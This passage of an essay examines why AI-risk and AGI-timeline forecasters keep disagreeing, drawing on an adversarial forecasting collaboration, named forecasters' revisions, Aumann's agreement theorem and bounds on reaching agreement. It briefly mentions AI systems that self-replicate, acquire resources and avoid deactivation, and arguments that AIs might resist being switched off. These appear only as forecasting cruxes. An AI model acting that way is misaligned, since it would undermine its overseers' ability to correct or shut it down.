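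Much of the change in estimates had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave the political response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were taking the risks more seriously than these participants had expected. Only one of the six cited something that sounds like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species have died out since humans arose. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the two groups had "converged very little".

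Misunderstanding the other side's case does not seem to explain much of the 200-fold difference in odds. At the end, the organizers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments closely matched the opponents' own. The concerned participants could explain why killing every human would be hard and why long chains of theoretical argument often fail. The skeptics could explain why AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources and resist being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper kind of understanding may exist that takes longer to reach.

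The researchers then asked whether the two sides expected different things in the near future. From about 250 candidate cruxes, they and the participants picked the most promising and forecast the risk of catastrophe if each one came true and if it didn't. The best crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. Among pairs with one person from each camp, Blake and Yael (both pseudonyms) were the median for this question.

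| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe at present | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Either answer would shift Blake's and Yael's estimates in the same direction, but Blake's would hardly change. If evaluators find the abilities, the gap between the two grows from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If they don't, it falls to about 19. Weighting these outcomes by a compromise between the pair's estimates of their likelihood, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to remove 5.35% of the disagreement. (The rounded figures in the table give slightly less.) This was the strongest crux they found, mainly because Yael would be less worried if evaluators hadn't found the abilities by 2030.

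Another of their questions asked whether at least three of five well-known AI alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. If that happened, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, while seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their estimate at all. One skeptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views gave no clear reason to follow. For the median pair, this question was expected to widen the disagreement by about 10%. The concerned participants treat other people's opinions as evidence, as Aumann's reasoners would, but only the opinions of people they already trust. It is difficult to see how two groups could reach agreement by talking if each regards the other's experts as uninformative.

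The participants did not follow the theorem's pattern. Every concerned participant began at 4% or more, and every skeptic ended at 2% or less. So on the first day, each concerned participant could have told each skeptic, "Your final estimate will be lower than my current one," and been right in all 121 pairs. Ideal reasoners with a common prior could not make such an announcement to each other and expect it to hold. The organizers had picked people because they disagreed, but this doesn't explain the result, since ideal reasoners picked the same way would have stopped differing in a predictable direction once they had heard each other.

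The project also collected forecasts closer to AGI timelines. Skeptics and concerned participants gave nearly the same chance, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But 2100 is so far away that this agreement leaves open most of what AGI forecasters argue about. The groups also disagreed widely about consequences. The median probability that world economic growth would exceed 15% in at least one year by 2070 was 2% among skeptics and 43% among concerned participants, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among skeptics and 2045 among concerned participants. Some skeptics explained that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that physical abilities would lag behind cognitive ones,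 and that societies might choose not to deploy what they had built.

Similar results occur outside arguments about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of these scholars could run a new study together to see who was right. Nobody can do that to test predictions about 2100, and the skeptics in particular wanted demonstrations more than arguments.

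### The same forecasters, from 2023 to 2026

Unlike the institute's volunteers, named forecasters have had years of further evidence. In November 2023, Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed their timelines with Ajeya Cotra, who is known for a detailed model of when transformative AI would become affordable. Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job to be about 40 years away. Cotra expected it much sooner, and Kokotajlo sooner still, in only a few years. By early 2025, Erdil's median for the same milestone had fallen to about 2055. In an essay that April, he estimated that remote work would be fully automated in about 2045, and by November 2026 his estimate was 2040.

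The gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts has narrowed from more than three decades to about thirteen years, but it is less clear that their views have converged. In 2023 Erdil's expected wait was roughly ten times as long as Kokotajlo's. In November 2026 Erdil expected to wait about another thirteen years and Kokotajlo somewhat over one, so the ratio had not shrunk, though the comparison is rough because the milestones differ a little. If new evidence shortens everyone's wait by the same proportion, their dates draw closer together even though nobody has moved towards anyone else's view.

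Erdil's account of his revisions fits this. In a 2025 podcast discussion with Matthew Barnett, then a colleague at the research group Epoch AI, he said he had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, having expected gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad to take twice as long. He had also underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue. Both developments were public, so Kokotajlo could see them too. Erdil did not attribute his revisions to anyone's arguments or to the fact that others disagreed with him.

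Barnett asked Erdil why, if every revision went in the same direction, he did not go all the way at once. A Bayesian who can foresee the direction of their next revision has not yet used everything they know, and should make the revision now. Erdil answered that the evidence did not all point one way. Revenue alone would have pushed him much closer to short timelines, but he saw no comparable trend in agency, the ability to plan, adapt and finish ordinary tasks. He then shortened his timeline again, and by 2026 he had done so three times in a row. A forecaster whose revisions were equally likely to go either way would do that one time in eight, so the run is only weak evidence that his revisions were predictable.

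Barnett and Erdil were unusually clear about why they disagreed. They asked when American economic growth would exceed 5% for several years running. Barnett's median forecast was 10 to 15 years away, and Erdil's was about 35. Much of the difference came from how they interpreted the same failures by AI models. In one puzzle by Colin Fraser, a model had to find a password in one of 16 files, and was told that if a file was empty, so were all lower-numbered files. The password had to be in the last file, but models opened files at random. In another, a model could pay $1 per file to search ten files for a password worth $3. Finding it would cost more than $5 on average, so the models should have declined to play, but they played anyway.

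Erdil took such mistakes as a sign that something basic was missing, which might need a new approach to AI. Barnett had also seen models get stuck in silly loops, but thought developers might well fix this within a few years by scaling up training on long tasks. He pointed out that AI had quickly gone from weak to strong in games, language and mathematics. Erdil replied that those successes had used a billionfold increase in computing power over a decade, which nobody could repeat, and that each solved problem had tended to uncover another. By the end they could describe their disagreement precisely in terms of Bayes' rule: they had seen the same evidence E but assigned it different probabilities under each hypothesis. Exchanging more evidence doesn't remove that kind of difference.

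The shared movement is clearer across more people. FutureSearch's chart follows forecasters who have given AGI dates at least twice. In 2023 and 2024 most of them moved their dates earlier, with a few exceptions such as Epoch's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. The chart has weaknesses, because its compiler had to judge whether people's definitions of AGI were similar enough to compare, grouped the forecasts into four dates, and estimated some of the uncertainty ranges.

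Even so, forecasters whose dates moved earlier, later and earlier again in step were responding to something in common. It could be the news or each other, and a chart of dates can't separate these causes. If they deferred strongly to each other, though, the early and late forecasters should have moved closer together, with some moving earlier while others moved later. One would expect people to move in step if they roughly agree about the weight of each new piece of evidence but started with different estimates. Ana and Ben did this in the first example, when a report tripled both their odds and left the ratio between them unchanged.

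Larger panels have not reached a consensus either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In its early results, experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about their speed. The survey can track opinion over time, but it does not organize arguments between opponents. Forecasters who rely on summaries of its results may also update on something the panel did not quite say. When the institute published the fifth wave in February 2026, with a question on when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the blog summary had lost the nuance of the full report.

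Forecasters at the AI Futures Project probably come closest to complete sharing, since they use the same model, see the same data and publish their updates together. Yet in their joint forecast of November 2026, the most confident forecaster still gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 more than three times the odds that the least confident did.

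## Are AGI forecasts common knowledge?

Kokotajlo and Erdil heard each other's probabilities in a recorded conversation, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters publish theirs side by side. This falls short of what the theorem requires, which is common knowledge of the forecasters' actual posteriors, because those may differ from the stated numbers. A forecaster could therefore reply that the theorem does not apply to them. How good this excuse is depends on how quickly the theorem's conclusion weakens as common knowledge becomes less than perfect.

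### How much doubt does a gap need?

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced "knows" in the definition of common knowledge with "assigns probability at least p". An event is common p-belief between Ana and Ben if both assign it probability at least p, both assign probability at least p to the event that they both do so, and so on. They proved that if two people share a prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this limit to 1 − p and showed that no smaller limit holds in general. At p = 1 the limit is zero, as in Aumann's theorem.

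In the card game, Ana's estimate of 1/3 and Ben's estimate of 1/2 are common p-belief for p up to 0.75. Both players are certain of both estimates, but Ben thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the card is a 4, in which case Ana would not be certain of his estimate. At p = 0.75, the two estimates can differ by at most 25 percentage points, and they differ by 17.

The proof applies Aumann's averaging step to two sets that nearly coincide. If the posteriors r1 and r2 are common p-belief, there is an event E, true in the actual state, such that whenever E is true, Ana and Ben each give probability at least p to E and at least p to the posteriors being r1 and r2. Let S1 be the set of states in which Ana gives E probability at least p, and let S2 be the same set for Ben. S1 is made up of whole cells of Ana's, and her posterior is r1 in each of them, so P(A given S1) = r1. Likewise, P(A given S2) =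 r2. Since both sets contain E, at least a share p of each set's probability lies in their overlap.

Let x be the probability of A within the overlap. Ana's r1 is a weighted average of x and the probability of A in the rest of S1, with a weight of at least p on x. It therefore lies between px and px + (1 − p). Ben's r2 lies in the same interval, whose width is 1 − p.

Suppose Ana puts the probability of AGI by 2035 at 10% and Ben puts it at 50%. Their forecasts differ by 40 points, so p can be at most 0.6. It can reach 0.6 in a lottery with 140 equally likely tickets, where Ana learns only whether the drawn ticket is blue and Ben learns only whether it is red.

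| Colour | Tickets | Tickets with AGI by 2035 | Ana's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| Red | 40 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Blue | 40 | 40 | 100% | 50% |

The ticket is white. Ana knows only that it is white or red, so she thinks it 60% likely that Ben's forecast is 50%. Ben knows only that it is white or blue, so he thinks it 60% likely that Ana's forecast is 10%. The same 60% recurs at every further level of their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

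Ana and Ben's forecasts differ only until they talk. When Ana says "10%", Ben can rule out blue, and when Ben says "50%", Ana can rule out red. That leaves 60 white tickets, ten of which have AGI by 2035, so both now say 17%. Kokotajlo gave more than 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. They have already told each other these figures, but p would still have to be below 0.7 for them.

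They might answer that the chain of beliefs must end somewhere, since nobody has a considered opinion about what Erdil thinks Kokotajlo thinks Erdil thinks. A case in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows why this matters less than it seems to. Someone draws a whole number, and two people know that it is almost certainly not 0. With no other information, they have common p-belief, for a p close to 1, that it isn't 0. Then one learns whether the number is 0, or 1 or 2, or 3 or 4, and so on, while the other learns whether it is 0 or 1, or 2 or 3, and so on. If the number is a million, both are now certain that it isn't 0, but they no longer have common p-belief for any p of one half or more. Each level of the chain extends the doubt to the next number, so it reaches a million after about a million levels.

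Morris proved that agreement depends on weak common p-belief, not on levels as remote as that. An event is weak common p-belief if it would be common p-belief once both people ignored some of their information, such as the hints. When this condition holds, the gap is at most 2(1 − p). When it fails, one can construct some quantity about which the two people disagree by at least (1 − p)/2.

Checking the condition can be simple, because any event with a prior probability of at least p is weak common p-belief. Suppose an onlooker who shares the forecasters' prior, and knows only what is openly known to both of them, is 95% sure that Kokotajlo's probability of an intelligence explosion is at least 40% and that Erdil's is at most 25%. These limits are generous, given what the two men said. Morris's result then allows a gap of at most 10 points, and Neeman's averaging argument, which also works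 here, reduces that to 5. But the limits are 15 points apart, so the onlooker would have to think it at least 15% likely that one of the two men really holds a probability outside them.

The bounds are in percentage points, so they allow large relative differences between small probabilities. If one person gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 3%, their odds differ thirtyfold, but a doubt of 3% is enough for the bounds to allow that gap.

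Two recent papers make the theorem harder to escape. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, extend the result to several ways of grading beliefs that do not use ordinary probabilities, so a forecaster who regards a percentage as only a rough degree of confidence is not automatically exempt. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, split the shortfall from common knowledge into two quantities. The first, δ, measures how imperfectly each person can tell whether a certain situation holds, and the second, ε, is the chance that the posteriors are not as supposed when it does. If both are small enough, the posteriors differ by at most (2δ + ε) ÷ (1 + δ). When δ and ε are equal, a gap of 40 points requires each to be at least about 15%.

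Pawlowitsch and colleagues also cover people who state ranges. If it is common knowledge only that Ana's posterior lies in one range and Ben's in another, the two ranges must overlap. "Above 50%" and "10 to 20%" do not overlap, so rounding cannot explain that disagreement.

Another of their results, which concerns averages over everything the prior allows, sets a looser limit on disagreement. If each person can predict the other's probability with a typical error of e, the typical gap between their probabilities is at most the square root of e. An error of one point (0.01) therefore permits a gap of 10 points, and an error of 9 points permits a gap of 30. Moderate uncertainty about what someone else believes could, in principle, go with much larger disagreement, although an upper limit does not show that such gaps would arise.

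### Two meanings of "AGI"

Aumann's theorem applies to probabilities for the same event, but forecasters may mean different things by AGI. Suppose Ana means AI that can do all remote work, Ben means AI that has pushed economic growth above 5% a year, and they agree about everything else. Both think there is a 25% chance that AI will be able to do all remote work by 2030, and another 25% chance that it will reach that point between 2031 and 2035. They give growth a 30% chance of passing 5% by 2035 in the first case and a 10% chance in the second, and they expect no such growth otherwise. Ana therefore puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50%, while Ben puts it at 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 10%. The 40-point gap disappears once each asks what the other means and they compare forecasts for the same event.

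Forecasters also treat these milestones as different. In their 2025 discussion, Erdil expected sustained economic growth above 5% to begin about five years after remote work was fully automated, and Barnett thought even human-level systems might have only a 70 to 80% chance of producing 30% annual growth.

Differences in how forecasters define AGI matter more as AI approaches the threshold. Suppose a strict definition takes three years longer to satisfy than a loose one. If a forecaster thinks the loose definition has a 2% chance of being met each year, the probability of meeting it within 35 years is 51%, against 48% for the strict one, so the wording hardly matters. If the yearly chance is 20% and the deadline is five years away, the probabilities are 67% and 36%. In February 2026 *Nature* published an argument that existing systems already count as AGI, and for someone who accepts it the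 probability is 100%.

A more precise definition of AGI helps only partly. If AGI means AI that can replace 99% of remote workers, its date may depend on the last few jobs that people keep because someone must be legally responsible, and that requirement has little to do with how capable AI is.

Still, differing definitions can't explain most of the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil. In 2023 their forecasts for the same milestone, AI that could do remote work, were more than three decades apart. In November 2026 both answered Patel's question about an intelligence explosion. They may have understood "more competent than any human expert" somewhat differently, but Erdil doubted the acceleration itself, and he would still doubt it under a looser reading of the phrase.

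### Medians and independent impressions

Erdil's median of 2040 is, on its own, compatible with any probability from 0 to 50% that full automation will arrive by 2029. Until he gives a figure for that date, readers have to guess his posterior, so it isn't known to them, let alone common knowledge.

That doesn't justify a difference between the medians themselves. Suppose Ana's median is 2030 and Ben's is 2040. Ana must then give AGI by 2035 a probability of at least 50%, and Ben at most 50%. If the medians were common knowledge, the rule about overlapping ranges would require both probabilities to be exactly 50%, and the same would hold for every other date between the medians. Ana would therefore have to give no chance to AGI arriving between 2030 and 2040. By contrast, Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, which also had a median of 2030, gave a 35% chance of arrival in the four years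 from January 2029.

Forecasters' medians can still differ by years when their forecasts fall slightly short of common knowledge. If each forecaster assigns about 3% a year to AGI arriving, a gap of 9 percentage points between their cumulative probabilities puts their medians three years apart. A thirteen-year difference would require a gap of about 39 points.

A forecaster may publish either an independent impression, which is what they would conclude from their own reading of the evidence, or an all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to what others believe. Aumann's theorem is about all-things-considered views, because an ideal reasoner's posterior takes account of everything they know, including other people's opinions. Two forecasters could publish very different independent impressions and privately hold the same all-things-considered view.

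In 2026 Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research and development a chance of perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He said he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to his view before deference, to avoid "deference cascades", in which people defer to figures that already contain deference. His distribution after deference is a bit wider, with a later median but also a higher probability of very early dates. He didn't think the difference mattered much, and he found the two views hard to separate because his own views come from talking to many people.

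How much published impressions could overstate disagreement depends on how much weight people give each other's views. If Ana publishes an impression of 10% and Ben publishes one of 50%, but each gives the other's a weight of one quarter, they actually believe 20% and 40%, and the gap between their beliefs is half the published gap. With weights of one half, both believe 30% and do not disagree at all. Greenblatt's account suggests a much smaller correction, at least for him. Kokotajlo's published figures already include some deference, as his choice of doubling time showed.

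Forecasters can mislead in the opposite direction, by publishing borrowed opinions as their own. The October 2022 forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* raises the suspicion that most people who quote a timeline have never formed one independently, and that their knowledge comes from perhaps ten people. Suppose three forecasters each announce a view that ought to double a listener's odds of AGI by 2035. The odds should rise eightfold if the three reached their views independently, but only double if two of them copied the third. A listener who can't tell which happened can't work back from the forecasts to the evidence, the way Ana did with Ben's coin tosses.

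A commenter on the post raised the subtler problem that someone who hears a technical argument for a date may believe the argument persuaded them when they were really deferring to the person who made it. If that is common, forecasters may not know whether their own figures are independent, and asking them to label them would only partly help.

### Does each believe the other is rational and sincere?

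People learn little from even a clearly labeled probability if they doubt the forecaster, who may be shading it for effect or reasoning badly. Another invented case shows how strong such a doubt has to be. Ana gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance on her own evidence. Ben, who has separate evidence and will say either 10% or 90%, says 10%. If his figure is sound, he says 10% nine times in ten when AGI is not coming by 2035 and one time in ten when it is. If it is worthless, he is equally likely to say either.

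If Ana trusts him completely, she moves to 10%. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that his figure is worthless, she moves to 22%. She stays above 45% only if she thinks that chance is more than 87%. Ordinary suspicion therefore reduces the influence of another person's opinion but does not come close to removing it.

Economists had proved that ideal traders with a common prior would not bet against each other merely because they had received different information. *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade* (Neeman, 1996) showed that this result fails once traders have even small doubts about each other's rationality. Neeman compares an irrational trader to one who usually reads the news on the way to work but might arrive late one day and leave the decision to a junior colleague. Bets of any size are possible even if nobody is late, as long as some traders suspect that others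 suspect it. This holds even if the traders' rationality is common p-belief for a p very close to 1. But their probabilities must still be close together if those probabilities are common p-belief for a high p.

The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration may have doubts as strong as Ana would need. Most of them would not have changed their forecasts at all if well-known alignment researchers had changed their minds. Such doubts could explain much of the gap between the two sides, but only if the skeptics treat the other side's judgement as almost worthless evidence.

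Imperfect common knowledge best explains disagreement over headline dates. "2027" and "2040" can differ partly because they refer to different milestones, and because a modest gap in probability can shift a median by many years. Imperfect common knowledge explains less of the disagreement when people give probabilities for the same event. A few points of unreported deference and a 5 or 10% doubt about what the other really believes could together explain perhaps half of the 30-point gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil.

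The adversarial collaboration leaves less room to explain disagreement by a lack of common knowledge, since its median skeptic and median concerned participant ended about 20 percentage points apart. If two people with those views shared a prior, there would have to be about 20% doubt somewhere in their beliefs about each other. Eight weeks of conversation should remove that kind of doubt first, yet the gap hardly closed.

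## Is limited time or computing power the obstacle?

Aumann's reasoners instantly and correctly work out everything that follows from what they know. People can't, so forecasters might blame their continued disagreement on limited time or computing power. Agreement may take more conversation than anyone has time for, or working out what another person's probability implies may be too hard. Ana and Ben would obviously agree if they told each other everything they knew, so Aaronson first guessed that even approximate agreement might require them to exchange nearly that much, but he then proved that it doesn't.

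### How many messages agreement takes

An older limit on the length of a conversation depends on how much the two people know. According to the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), Ana and Ben reach exact agreement in fewer steps than the total number of cells in their two partitions. In the card game each has three cells, so they need fewer than six steps. But if each knows the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, each has more than a million cells, and the limit is above two million steps.

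Aaronson required only that Ana and Ben bring their estimates within ε of each other, and he allowed them to fail with a small probability δ, measured by their common prior. He proved that they then need at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much either of them knows.

The proof can be explained in terms of their errors. Suppose each probability gets a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always gets a penalty of 0.25. Ana's expected error is her average penalty over all the states that the prior allows, weighted by their probabilities. When she states her probability, Ben can combine what he learns from it with what he already knows, so his reply has an expected error no higher than hers. The improvement is exactly the average squared gap between her number and his. This follows from the averaging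 step in Aumann's proof. Over all the states in which Ana says 1/3, Ben's replies average 1/3, and their average squared distance from 1/3 is the amount by which his expected error is lower than hers.

The card game shows the account at work.

| Stage | Latest probability | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | Ana's | 0.148 |
| After Ana speaks | Ben's | 0.111 |
| After Ben replies | Ana's | 0.074 |
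| After Ana speaks again | Ben's | 0.074 |

Each of the first two messages lowers the error by 0.037, which is also the average squared gap between the two players at that point. After the second message, the gap is zero in every state and the error stops falling.

If, after some message, there is still a probability of at least δ that the two numbers differ by more than ε, then the average squared gap is at least δε², and that message has lowered the expected error by at least that much. The error can't fall below zero, so the number of such messages is limited. Aaronson's count allows a total fall of 1, but someone who follows the prior starts with an expected error of at most 0.25, so a quarter of his number is enough.

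| Come within | Except with probability | Aaronson's limit | Limit if the error starts at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 25% | 64 messages | 16 messages |
| 10 points | 10% | 1,000 | 250 |
| 5 points | 5% | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 1% | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

The same reasoning applies to a gap as wide as the one between Kokotajlo and Erdil. If two people with a common prior had an even chance of being 30 points apart after each message, each message would lower the expected error by at least 0.045, and after five messages too little error would remain for a sixth such reduction. A particular conversation can last longer, as the one about the 3,280 tickets did, but only if that conversation was unlikely to occur.

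Most conversations should also be much shorter than the limits. To come near them, Aaronson had to design a strange case in which each of Ana's facts matters only in combination with one of Ben's, so every message that closes one gap opens another. Instead of giving exact figures, the two people can each say whether their probability is clearly above, clearly below or close to what an onlooker would estimate from the conversation alone, although Aaronson's proof for this version allows about 3,000 times as many messages. Groups can also reach agreement, but the number of messages grows in proportion to the size of the group, and faster if members hear each other only through intermediaries.

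In this model, the messages are the only new information. *Agreeing to disagree politically* objects that the result no longer holds if other evidence keeps arriving, as it does in AI. Private news can open a new gap after the old one has closed, so agreement may not last. But each reply still reflects the information in the previous statement, and every wide gap between a statement and the reply still uses up part of the original 0.25. News can spread the disagreements over a longer period, but it doesn't raise the limit on their number.

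A more serious limitation is that δ is a probability under the common prior. If the prior is badly wrong, the true state may be one that both people considered very unlikely, and Aaronson could not prove how long they would then need to reach agreement. He did prove that two such people start a conversation expecting to agree. He remarked that real opponents usually expect neither to convince nor to be convinced.

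Stating a probability takes seconds, and the participants in the adversarial collaboration spent dozens of hours on theirs. Aaronson's talk *The Communication Cost of Agreement* (2004) concludes that a lack of time to communicate can't be what keeps people from agreeing. That conclusion holds for people with a common prior.

### The cost of working out a reply

Interpreting another person's probability can take an enormous amount of work. If 10,000 yes-or-no facts describe a state of the world, there are 2^10,000 states, and an ideal Ben would consider every one that fits Ana's number. Aaronson therefore also studied people who can only judge whether the event happens in a fully described state and draw a random state that fits what either of them might know. For AGI, this means imagining a detailed future that fits one's own evidence, or the evidence the other person might have, and judging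 whether AGI arrives in it by 2035.

With these abilities Ana can imitate an ideal reasoner. Before the conversation, she imagines many states that fit her knowledge. For each one, she imagines many states that fit what Ben would know in it, then for each of those, many that fit what she would know, and so on, with one level for every message to come. When Ben states a probability, she gives more weight to the branches in which he would have said something close to it, and recalculates her own. Both add a little random noise to the probabilities they state, because otherwise a tiny sampling error could make Ana send a message that means something quite different to Ben. If they imagine enough states, even a referee with unlimited computing power who sees everything they know and the whole conversation can hardly tell them from ideal reasoners.

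The number of states they must imagine does not depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for the very loose standard of coming within 50 points of each other half the time, Aaronson's formula gives more than 2^36,864 states, a number with over 11,000 digits. For coming within 10 points all but 10% of the time, the term 1/(δ³ε⁶) in the exponent is about two million times larger.

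No forecaster could follow this procedure. Aaronson thinks people would need much less computation in practice, because his reasoners have to generate states blindly and discard nearly all of them to find those in which Ben would have said 20%, whereas a person who hears a surprising opinion usually thinks directly of what might have caused it. He conjectured, but did not prove, that a better method would shrink the exponent. His result does rule out the explanation that AI is too large a subject for people with a common prior to agree about, but it leaves open whether people could do the remaining computation.

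Aaronson's limits also depend heavily on the common prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses his limit on messages to illustrate how powerful that assumption is, then drops it and analyses how people or machines with different priors could find a common one.

### People who know they reason imperfectly

In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), Hanson considers people who know that they fall short of perfect Bayesian reasoning. A "Bayesian wannabe" can't do all the calculations but can imagine having done them, and wants their actual estimates to be as close as possible to the ones they would then have. The difference between the two estimates is the person's error. Hanson's main result applies to two wannabes who want to share a prior and agree that their estimates pass certain simple consistency checks. They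 can agree to disagree about a fact only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60% and Ben puts it at 20%. Let p be the chance of AGI by 2035 given only what is common knowledge between them. Because they share a prior, p is the same for both, and if they reasoned perfectly their estimates would average p. Ana's average error is therefore 60 − p and Ben's is 20 − p, so hers is 40 points higher whatever p is. If each thinks their own average error is zero, Ana must think Ben's is −40 and Ben must think Ana's is +40. If they agreed that Ana was 20 points too high and Ben 20 points too low, both would move to 40% and no longer disagree.

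Private information doesn't affect an average error, because the average covers all the possible states and so has the same value whichever of them is real. A forecaster therefore can't defend a lasting disagreement just by citing conversations with people at AI companies, and has to argue that the other forecaster makes larger errors. Hanson had already announced a version of this result in an online post, *Re: Opinions as Evidence*, under the title "Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information".

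The result makes the computational excuse harder to use, although that title sounds like support for it. Ana's limited brainpower is a reason to doubt her own 60% as well as Ben's 20%, so to keep her number she has to claim that her limits matter less than his. Cowen and Hanson apply the same reasoning to habits of thought. Everyone approaches a question with a particular style of analysis, some chosen assumptions and whatever they have been thinking about lately. Cowen and Hanson argue that someone who doesn't know which of these starting points is most reliable should want to average over many of them. Another person's opinion is valuable partly because it comes from a different starting point.

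Aaronson pointed out that Hanson's result does not supply a procedure for reaching agreement. Two Bayesian wannabes might agree about every question of pure calculation and still not know how to agree about AGI. The consistency checks also exclude some real forecasters, such as any AI expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament whose answers about economic growth contradicted each other. Others can't infer much from a person's error if that person's estimates are inconsistent.

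### Agreement without a prior

Newer work offers practical procedures that don't need a common prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor and a computer model that predict something about a new patient every day. They take turns stating probabilities until they are within ε of each other, then learn the outcome. The only requirement is "conversation calibration", which anyone can check against the record. For example, on the days when the doctor said 30% and the model replied 60%, the outcome should have occurred 60% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers at every stage, and for the doctor's replies to the model.

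This is enough to produce agreement. Suppose that on 100 days the doctor says 30%, the model replies 60%, and the doctor repeats 30%. The outcome can't have occurred on both 30 and 60 of those days, so at least one of the two is not calibrated. Collina and colleagues proved that if both are calibrated, their predictions come within ε of each other on all but a share δ of the days after at most 1/(δε²) rounds, the same limit as Aaronson's. Their final predictions are also more accurate than their first ones.

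The computing requirements are modest. Collina and colleagues describe a method that makes any predictive model meet the condition in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Ideal reasoners with a correct prior meet the condition automatically, so Aaronson's theorem becomes a special case. If the doctor and the model only have to agree on which treatment is best, to within ε in value, they need about 1/(δε) rounds, or 100 when δ and ε are both 10%.

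*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the predictions two sides agree on after such an exchange are as good as those of the best model, from a given class, that uses both sides' evidence. However, according to *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), people who only tell each other which action they think best may have to exchange arbitrarily many bits to get a similarly good result, even on problems that a short exchange of better-chosen messages would settle.

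So agreement doesn't require superhuman calculation, at least about patients. But Collina and colleagues' guarantees cover long series of predictions with known outcomes, and AGI arrives only once. If forecasters rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, there would be 121 possible pairs of statement and reply. Checking each pair on 30 cases would take 3,630 resolved questions for a single round of conversation. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 38 resolved questions by mid-2025, and none of them was about whether AGI had arrived by 2035. If the doctor and the model keep repeating 30% and 60%, patients' outcomes soon show who is miscalibrated. Kokotajlo and Erdil can repeat their numbers until the deadline passes, and even then a single outcome will be weak evidence of which of them was calibrated.

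### Futures that nobody has listed

The results that assume a common prior also assume that both people accept the same list of possible states. As Cowen and Hanson put it, the two must agree on what would be true in each imaginable world and argue only about which world is real. AGI forecasters who run a simulation many times are drawing at random from a set of possible futures, much as Aaronson's reasoners draw samples. But Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model, and so for futures it can't generate. He could not have learned how far to move the dates by running the same simulation more times.

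Sometimes one person has not thought of a possibility. Suppose Ben has never considered that AI might speed up AI research, so he imagines only futures in which AI improves steadily or stalls. Ana says 60%. Ben can find no state in which someone with Ana's evidence would say 60%, so applying Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. He can only conclude that she reasons badly or that his list of states is incomplete. Logicians and economists have developed formal models of such gaps, and *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) is part of that literature.

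Ana can fill this gap in a minute by explaining her idea, so unconceived hypotheses explain little of the disagreement between forecasters who have argued at length. Kokotajlo and Erdil both described the software-only singularity in their own words, and the skeptics and concerned participants could restate each other's arguments. Once Ben understands the idea, he must still decide how probable it is. His old probabilities already add up to 100%, and neither Bayes' rule nor more computing power determines whether he should move 5% or 40% to the new idea.

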